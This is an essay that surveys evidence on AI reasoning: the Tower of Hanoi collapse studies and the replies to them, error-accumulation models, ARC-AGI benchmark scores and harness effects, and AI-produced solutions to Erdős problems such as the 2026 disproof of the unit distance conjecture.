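By 2025 reasoning models could write thousands of tokens before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether this had stopped models from failing on problems that need more steps. They used four puzzles that they could lengthen without changing the rules. One was Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

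Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, was nearly perfect with five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts but failed with nine. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although most were far below their token limits.

Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as without it, both in Tower of Hanoi and in a less familiar puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. Shojaee and colleagues found this striking because following a method should take less computation than discovering one.

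The mistakes were also inconsistent. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the 50th move with twelve. A solver following the standard method would make the same opening moves in both, because the shortest twelve-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution.

A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the collapse. If we take "nearly perfect" with five disks to mean that Claude solved 95% of the puzzles, it got about 99.8% of moves right. At that rate, it should have solved eight-disk puzzles about two-thirds of the time.

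### Which replies hold?

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argues that the experiment was at fault. The language model Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

One objection was that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 is enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen. The objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Apple's revised paper leaves out those with more than twelve disks, but it doesn't explain a collapse at eight. Lawsen acknowledged that accuracy fell well before the limit and suggested that models stopped before they had to, quoting one that had cut its answer short "to avoid making this too long". But a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around the 40th of 255.

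Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. This version adds a difficulty, because the model has to work out from the current position which stage of the solution it has reached, but it removes the need for a very long answer.

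Lawsen was correct in his second objection, that Apple had set some river-crossing puzzles with no solution and counted the answers as failures. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

Shojaee and colleagues replied, correctly, that most of the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles using a two-person boat, which are solvable for at most three pairs, and it solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. So the number of moves isn't what makes river crossing hard, and the original results are poor evidence of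 a general collapse.

The third objection concerned the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from few trials. The models could therefore produce the method in some form, but this is weak evidence of reasoning, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook programming exercise and its solution must appear many times in the training data. Apple made the same point to defend its ban on tools.

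These corrections don't explain why models in the Apple study that could state a correct procedure couldn't follow it reliably for a few hundred moves.

### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

Sinha and colleagues argue that such failures come from executing the steps, not from planning them. They designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists many common words, each with a number. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer directly, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

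Accuracy on each turn also got worse as the conversation continued. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to vary how many totals were wrong. The models made more mistakes at turn 100 when more of the earlier totals were wrong, and larger models were no less affected. This may be because models learn to continue text plausibly, and another error is a plausible way to continue a text full of errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Their earlier chains of thought were no longer in the conversation, and they didn't refer back to their old answers.

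Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning version, R1, completed more than 100. At a success rate of 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 steps and GPT-5 reached 2,176, or about 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5. But a sum is easier than Tower of Hanoi, because numbers can be added in any order, whereas each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on all the moves before it.

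A growing error rate can look just like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that small inaccuracies build up as a model processes a long text, and that it makes a mistake once their combined size crosses a threshold. In the version of the formula they recommend, accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

$$a(c) = P\!\left(\chi^2_q < \frac{q}{r\,c^2}\right),$$

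where $r$ is a noise rate, $q$ is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and $\chi^2_q$ is the sum of the squares of $q$ random numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. When $q = 2$, this simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$.

Suppose a model with $q = 2$ solves 95% of 31-move puzzles. The formula then gives 52% for 63 moves, 16% for 127 and 4% for 255. These rates are close to the actual results for five to eight disks, and the formula produces the drop without any change in the model's method. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, but deviated in some and failed completely in one. The simpler $p^n$ fitted poorly. Their explanation also fits Apple's finding that removing random sampling from DeepSeek-R1 didn't prevent the collapse, because the inaccuracies they describe arise inside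 the network.

Steps also differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the strategy for several long puzzles and found that errors clustered on a few hard steps. A model can therefore have high average accuracy per step and still fail nearly every problem that includes one of those hard steps.

These results make a collapse in accuracy weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned the method. The failure still matters, since a person who wants a correct answer gains little from a model that has learned the method but makes mistakes applying it. The results also suggest different remedies, such as checking each step or having a program do the calculation.

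### Chain of thought outside the training distribution

A chain of thought splits a long problem into short ones, which should help only if the model can write a longer chain than those it was trained on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested this on models trained from scratch in an artificial environment. The researchers therefore knew exactly what was in the training data, which nobody studying GPT-4 does. They varied the task, the length of the problem and the format of the question, and concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" when a problem is outside the training distribution.

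The design gives clear results for the models tested, but those results may not apply to large models. When a model trains only on a narrow set of artificial exercises, little in the data teaches it that their length can vary. Bubeck's example of the equation-solving networks illustrates this. Large models have trained on calculations, proofs and programs of many lengths. It is also much harder to determine what lies outside their training distribution, so a sharp boundary in an artificial setting doesn't show where the boundary is for large models, or how often a user will cross it.

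Small size and narrow data can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3, a large model trained on a wide range of text, also failed on longer multiplications after Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned it. The training method probably matters too. Both experiments mainly trained models to imitate examples, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it.

Specially trained models can sometimes solve problems much longer than those they trained on. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models with a different design from GPT-4's learned to use an external memory. They generalized to graphs with 1,000 points on one reasoning task, but generalized much less on Tower of Hanoi. The planning experiments by Corrêa and colleagues are more relevant to large models than any of these small-scale studies, because they found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve most of their Blocks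 World tasks, which involved up to hundreds of blocks, without tools.

### Long tasks in 2026

Models have become much better at arithmetic since *Faith and Fate*. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that GPT-4o struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, while the reasoning model o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Math is hard* that models still don't understand multiplication, however much data they train on, and that 70% accuracy isn't good enough for arithmetic.

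By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on the seven multiplications in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check with numbers of up to nine digits. The answer to its hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is easy to find online, so the models' correct answers to 1,234,567 × 8,901,234 are better evidence. *LLM Mental Math* also reports that no model solved the hardest problem in May 2025, but its answer key was wrong at the time, so that result is not a fair baseline.

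The leading models of 2025 still made mistakes on very long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and giving only the answer. Accuracy fell with length for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of their errors, the model either lined up the numbers wrongly or made a carrying error, where it carried a 1 when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. If a sum had $n$ such borderline columns, the chance of avoiding a carrying error was roughly $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the error rate per borderline column. The simple formula works better here because it counts only the hard steps.

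When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it solved nearly all the sums. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found a similar contrast on puzzles that required more than 20 swaps to put a list in order. Twelve models, the newest of them Claude Opus 4.5, solved 17% to 42% of these by chain of thought and 76% to 94% with a search program. The program found the solution by itself, so the second range mainly measures whether a model can call a tool and copy its output. The reasoning models also ran at medium effort, which probably understates what they could do without the program.

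A harness can make a model more reliable without giving it a solver. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves and sampled answers for each move until one answer led by a set number of votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. If errors are independent, each vote is right 99% of the time, and all wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of four lets a wrong move through about once in 96 million moves. The harness supplied the division into steps, so the result is evidence of reliable execution and not of planning.

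Newer models also do more without writing out any steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks without a chain of thought, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4. The tests had become too easy to show where Astra fails, so the researchers had to add ten imaginary benchmarks of harder tasks, and assume it would score zero on them, to get a rough estimate of its time horizon.

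The evaluation group METR measures the length of practical tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The task length at which models succeed half the time has grown exponentially, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of test tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A day of programming involves far more steps than an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, but an agent can run its program, find errors and fix them. Since one wrong step then need not cause failure, $p^n$ is no longer a good estimate of the agent's chance of finishing.

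## Can models solve puzzles designed to be new to them?

GPT-4 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that people can mostly solve without practice. By November 2026 the best models scored 98.5%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules or goals. The models had probably been trained on similar grid puzzles, but it is harder to tell whether they had been trained on similar games.

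Most of the tests described so far are altered or longer versions of tasks common in training data, such as addition or stacking blocks. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, wanted each puzzle to have its own rule, so that practicing one would help little with the next.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score on a known task measures skill, which developers can increase as much as they like by writing their own knowledge into a program or training it on more examples. He imagined a program that stores situations with the right move for each, then looks up the closest match to any new one. With enough stored situations, it would master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited examples, but it would never get better at generalizing.

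His real example was OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some more general ability to learn it. A machine may have got its skill in another way. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns its priors (the knowledge it starts with) and its experience into new skills. Schematically, it is

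$$\operatorname{average}\left[\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right],$$

where the average runs over a chosen range of tasks. If two learners with the same priors reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. A task that the learner or its developer has already prepared for adds little, because it takes little generalizing. By this measure GPT-4's bar exam result is unimpressive, given how much the model had read.

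On this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree and depends on the range of tasks. Chollet also thought that a comparison between a person and a machine is fair only if they start with similar priors, which matters when we interpret the scores.

### One puzzle

The original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet kept 200 private. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with one grid in each pair showing the result of changing the other. The solver has to work out the rule behind the changes and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet believed people are born with or learn very early, such as the idea that objects persist and can touch, counting to about ten, and simple geometry.

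Here is a small puzzle modelled on one of his, with R for a red square, B for a blue one and a dot for an empty one:

```
Example 1, before      Example 1, after
. . . . . . .          . . . . . . .
R R . . . B B          . . . R R B B
R . . . . B B          . . . R . B B

Example 2, before      Example 2, after
. . R .                . . . .
. R R .                . . . .
. . . .                . . R .
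. . . .                . R R .
. B B .                . B B .

Test, before           Test, after
. B . . . . .          ?
. B . . . R .
. B . . R R R
```

In both examples, the red shape slides towards the blue one until they touch. The rule "move red three squares to the right" fits example 1 but not example 2. In the test grid, the red shape slides two squares to the left to touch the blue one, so the middle row becomes `. B . R . . .` and the bottom row `. B R R R . .`.

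### From near zero to 98%

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by Chollet for the foundation he co-founded to run the competitions, gives GPT-4's score as near zero.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
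|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | — |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | near 0% | — |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | — |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | — |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | — |
| April 2025 | o3 as released, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

Chollet called the result from the preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 a genuine breakthrough, and wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced it. He thought older models retrieved and ran small "programs" stored during training, while o3 searched through possible chains of thought to combine such programs into a new one. He acknowledged that his account of how o3 worked was speculation.

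The o3 score is harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. Six attempts also cost about $26 per puzzle, when ARC Prize could pay a person roughly $5 to solve one. The version that made 1,024 attempts cost about $4,560 per puzzle and scored 12 points higher.

The released o3, which OpenAI had not directly trained on the ARC puzzles, scored 53%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Its lower score can't be attributed to the lack of ARC training alone, because it was a different model from the earlier o3, tuned for use in products and with less computing power available per question.

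ARC Prize announced the harder ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People take about five minutes to solve each one, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* table.

Competition entries, which have to run offline on limited hardware, caught up in 2026. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that four teams scored above the organisers' 85% threshold for the grand prize in the results announced on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen's system came first with 91.25% on the private puzzles.

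### How practice got in

The private puzzles stayed private, but they closely resembled the public ones. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that few private ones would be new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with both grid benchmarks, "either incidentally or intentionally" (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

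Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers, without naming ARC or explaining that the numbers stand for colours. In its chain of thought, the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC uses. It could hardly have guessed which number stood for which colour, so its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material. This doesn't establish that Google generated practice puzzles, or how much the exposure raised the model's score.

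In 2019, Chollet recommended that benchmarks avoid tasks for which developers can generate new examples at will. ARC's tasks turned out to be of this kind once language models could write the examples. Training on these examples may lead to the kind of shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues produced with murder mysteries.

Very small systems give a more direct reason to doubt that a good ARC score requires general intelligence. ARC Prize gave its top paper award of 2025 to a model with about 7 million parameters, which scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde reports that a small network trained from scratch for an hour and a half scored 44% on the public puzzles. Both systems can only do ARC puzzles, so scoring around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general intelligence, though neither system came close to 98%.

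### Games without instructions

Chollet suggested in 2019 that an interactive test would measure learning more directly than fixed puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, is a set of interactive games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and can act by pressing a few keys, undoing a move or clicking on a square. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by experimenting what the objects are, what the keys do and how to win. Each game has several levels. The first are easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

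The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to avoid similarities to existing video games. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, 55 of which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. This addresses a flaw in the earlier benchmarks, whose private puzzles resembled the public ones.

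A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap slightly above 1, and zero for a level that it doesn't finish. Ten human actions against a model's 100 give a score of 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A model that finished the first three levels with twice as many actions as the baseline would score

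$$\frac{(1+2+3)\times 0.25}{15} = 10\%.$$

The human baseline is demanding. The designers had ten members of the public try each game for the first time, and kept a game if at least two completed it. For each level, $h$ is roughly the middle result among the people who finished it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

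### Six months of scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would score 6.7% on a five-level game just by matching people on the first level, so the leading models made little progress. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July.

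GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% with two different harnesses, the software that feeds a model its task and carries out its actions. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of objects and plan its moves.

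| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

### What the two harnesses change

With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations so the model can still use what it worked out earlier. Neither harness gives the model a description of the games or a strategy.

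OpenAI had pointed out the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved an old open problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. They found that the official harness let the model see its past moves and brief notes but discarded its reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

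OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarizes a conversation when it gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

Astra's results fit this explanation. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every effort level from medium upwards. Extra reasoning at each move helps more when a model has lost its earlier reasoning, because it has more to work out again.

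### Does the harness or the model deserve the credit?

ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. A harness can convert the grid into a list of objects, show what changed after each move, or contain a strategy for such games. The score then partly measures the ingenuity of whoever wrote the harness. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that the benchmark leaves open choices such as how to present the grid.

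In an early test, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that success with a hand-built harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, and argued that a truly general system wouldn't need one.

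Scores on the public games are especially weak evidence. *Memento 3* (2026) reports a system that completed all 25 in 7,518 actions, fewer than half the human baseline of 17,135. But its designers could study those games, and ARC Prize has published a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

This objection applies much less to the provider's adapter, which adds memory but no knowledge of the games. People also keep their thoughts between moves, so the adapter score seems fairer for comparing a model with a person. The standard score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, although it favours those that take good notes.

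We can also separate the two influences by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Reasoning discarded | Reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (private games), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (private games) | 99.9% (private games) |

Retaining their reasoning helped both models considerably. But GPT-6 Astra without retained reasoning still did better than GPT-5.6 Sol with it, even though Astra was playing the harder private games. Better memory can't explain that difference, so most of the progress between July and September came from the model. An earlier attempt to improve scores with software alone had achieved little. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May 2026 run by the agent OpenClaw, which had memory and could execute code, that scored 5.2% on the public games.

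In the open competition, by contrast, teams may build systems specifically for the games. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a rival system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices rather than any single component.

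### Did failure show a lack of general intelligence?

GPT-4's failure on ARC-AGI-1 revealed a real weakness. GPT-4 was evidently bad at working out an unfamiliar rule from three or four examples, which is an important part of general intelligence on almost any definition. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and a simple search program did better. ARC Prize reported in 2026 that even the newest models still did poorly on these puzzles if they answered without a long chain of thought.

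GPT-4's low ARC score doesn't show that it had no general intelligence. If ARC scores ranked systems by how general they are, a 7-million-parameter network that can only do grid puzzles would rank far above GPT-4, which could write programs and pass the bar exam. Chollet could reply that the network got its score through practice, which his definition counts against it. But in that case the score by itself, high or low, doesn't measure intelligence as he defines it.

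The comparison with people also falls short of Chollet's condition that the priors be similar. People see the puzzle as a picture, and Chollet noted that human brains have machinery that evolved for moving around in two dimensions. A language model usually receives the grid as text, which on ARC-AGI-3 means 4,096 squares for every frame. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, more than planning, determines how well systems do on these games. The foundation disagrees, noting that Opus 4.6 could solve the variant mentioned above from the same text once it had the right strategy, but one game is weak evidence about the others.

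The first ARC-AGI-3 scores were an even worse guide to how far models had to go. Every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026, and The Decoder reported that the benchmark's creators took this to show how far AI was from human-like adaptability. A little over five months later, a model was more efficient than the human baseline. The March models couldn't play the games, but the harness made them look worse by discarding their reasoning. The scoring formula also exaggerates the speed of progress. A model that finishes every level with three times the human number of actions scores 11%, and its score rises to 100% if it cuts its actions to the human level.

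### Does a perfect score show that it is present?

Practice on the public games probably doesn't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%, because it was tested on private games that were harder and deliberately different. Leaks are possible but probably minor. To test companies' models, ARC Prize has to send the private games through the companies' own servers, and it acknowledges a small risk that they leak.

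Practice on synthetic games is harder to rule out. A company could have a model write thousands of games with hidden rules and then train its models on them, much as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects happened with the grid puzzles. The foundation wants its official scores to come from models that nobody has specially prepared for the benchmark, but an outside tester can't inspect the training data. By mid-November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%. We'd expect such scores if reasoning models had become better at exploring unfamiliar situations in general, but also if all three companies had trained on similar games.

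Even so, such practice would have had to teach something fairly broad. The designers rejected pairs of games that a single, much shorter program could solve, so there is no one trick to learn. If a model has practised on many invented games and can then work out the rules and goal of a new one in fewer moves than most people, it has learned how to explore, at least in games of this kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the remaining objection, that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class instead of general intelligence.

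Cost is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a run that cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, which is expensive for a game that takes a person around 20 minutes at most. But the competition entries scored over 70% using one graphics card for nine hours. Even if high cost shows that a model is inefficient, the model may still be able to learn.

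Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence divides skill by priors plus all experience, including training. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken within a game, not the model's reasoning between moves or anything it read or practised beforehand. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% therefore shows that it learns new games of this kind from very little experience of them, but not that it is as intelligent as a person by Chollet's definition, because nobody has measured its priors or the rest of its experience.

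### What Chollet and ARC Prize conclude

Chollet never treated a high score on ARC as proof of AGI. In 2019 he called his claims for ARC highly speculative and warned that the puzzles might have "unintelligent shortcuts". When o3 scored over 75% on them, he wrote that it wasn't AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

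The April 2026 paper on ARC-AGI-3, which lists Chollet as benchmark designer, said that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. The foundation still thinks something is missing, despite the perfect score. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

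This may be a harder standard than the one Chollet set in 2024. Ordinary people could solve the first three benchmarks, but many might struggle to come up with a new idea on demand. If they find ARC-AGI-4 hard, a model's failure on it won't count against AGI by Chollet's 2024 standard.

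## What do solutions to unsolved problems show?

In 2026, language models solved many open mathematical problems, including some that specialists had worked on for decades. Because a model can't copy a solution that nobody has written, these solutions are the clearest evidence that such models can go beyond their training data. However, the solutions differ a lot in how much of the reasoning was new.

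When researchers test a model on an open problem, they don't need to search the training data for duplicates or guess whether a disguised question is harder than the original. But they must check that the problem is really open. In October 2025, OpenAI publicly mistook solved problems for open ones.

### Ten problems that already had answers

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős on a website. In a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems", but it had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom called the post a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), Bloom explained that "open" on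 his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

The search was useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which presents the work as a literature search, mentions a problem from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. But finding an old paper is retrieval, and doesn't show whether GPT-5 could have solved the problem.

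It happened again at Christmas, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two hobbyists in their early twenties, posted an AI proof of Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Barreto and Price succeeded on 4 January with Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems marked open and reported solutions to 13 of them. Four of the solutions were new and nine were forgotten ones, so about two-thirds of the 13 problems had already been solved.

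Barreto and Price also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they let it treat the problem as easier. One would expect this effect in a system trained to continue text, since discussions of open problems rarely end in a proof. A failure on an open problem can therefore come from the prompt.

### New answers and new ideas

A solution can be new without containing a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and took only a straightforward change to a well-known technique to solve.

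Other solutions combine known techniques in a way that nobody had tried. The rarest solutions introduce a new method, which other mathematicians can recognize by using it on their own problems. The boundaries are blurry, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known results in ways that can amount to real research. They add that a small tweak everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem, and that experts can need a long time to tell a significant idea from repackaged work.

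### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about $2n$ pairs, and a finer grid can give more. If the spacing is $1/\sqrt{5}$, each point away from the edge has eight others at distance 1, because $5 = 1^2 + 2^2$ and there are eight ways to move 1 step along one axis and 2 along the other. That makes about $4n$ pairs. Replacing 5 with 5 × 13 = 65 gives each of these points 16 neighbours at distance 1, and 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32.

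Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours, but the primes get larger and the grid has to grow quickly to make room for them. Erdős's grids therefore have about

$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $c$ is a constant, and the exponent sinks back towards 1 as $n$ grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above 1, and most experts agreed. The best upper bound, of order $n^{4/3}$, dates from 1984.

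In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős problems. For infinitely many $n$, the model's arrangements have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for a fixed $\delta > 0$.

The grid points are the numbers $a + bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. Mathematicians know many richer number systems, which they call number fields. A field's degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for the field that contains Erdős's grid. OpenAI's model kept a fixed list of primes and let the degree grow without limit. As it grows, each prime on the list breaks into more and more factors, and these do the doubling for which Erdős had needed ever larger primes. If $f$ is half the degree, the construction gives at most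 $B^f$ points and at least about $A^f$ pairs, where $A$ and $B$ are constants and $A > B$. The exponent then stays near or above

$$\frac{\log A}{\log B} > 1$$

however large $f$ becomes.

The proof needs infinitely many fields whose complexity stays limited as their degree grows. Work that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964 already provided them. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents their version, in which the exponent exceeds 1 by about $6 \times 10^{-38}$ for one explicit choice of primes. Will Sawin of Princeton then raised the exponent to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

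### How original was it?

Most of the parts were already in the literature. Others had used number fields of growing degree to pack spheres and build error-correcting codes, and had counted the relevant numbers in a single fixed field. The companion paper identifies the use of growing degree as new in this setting.

Sawin explained that people had missed it because the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one richer field and use more and more primes. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it too daunting to pursue. In its chain of thought, the model suggested that enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

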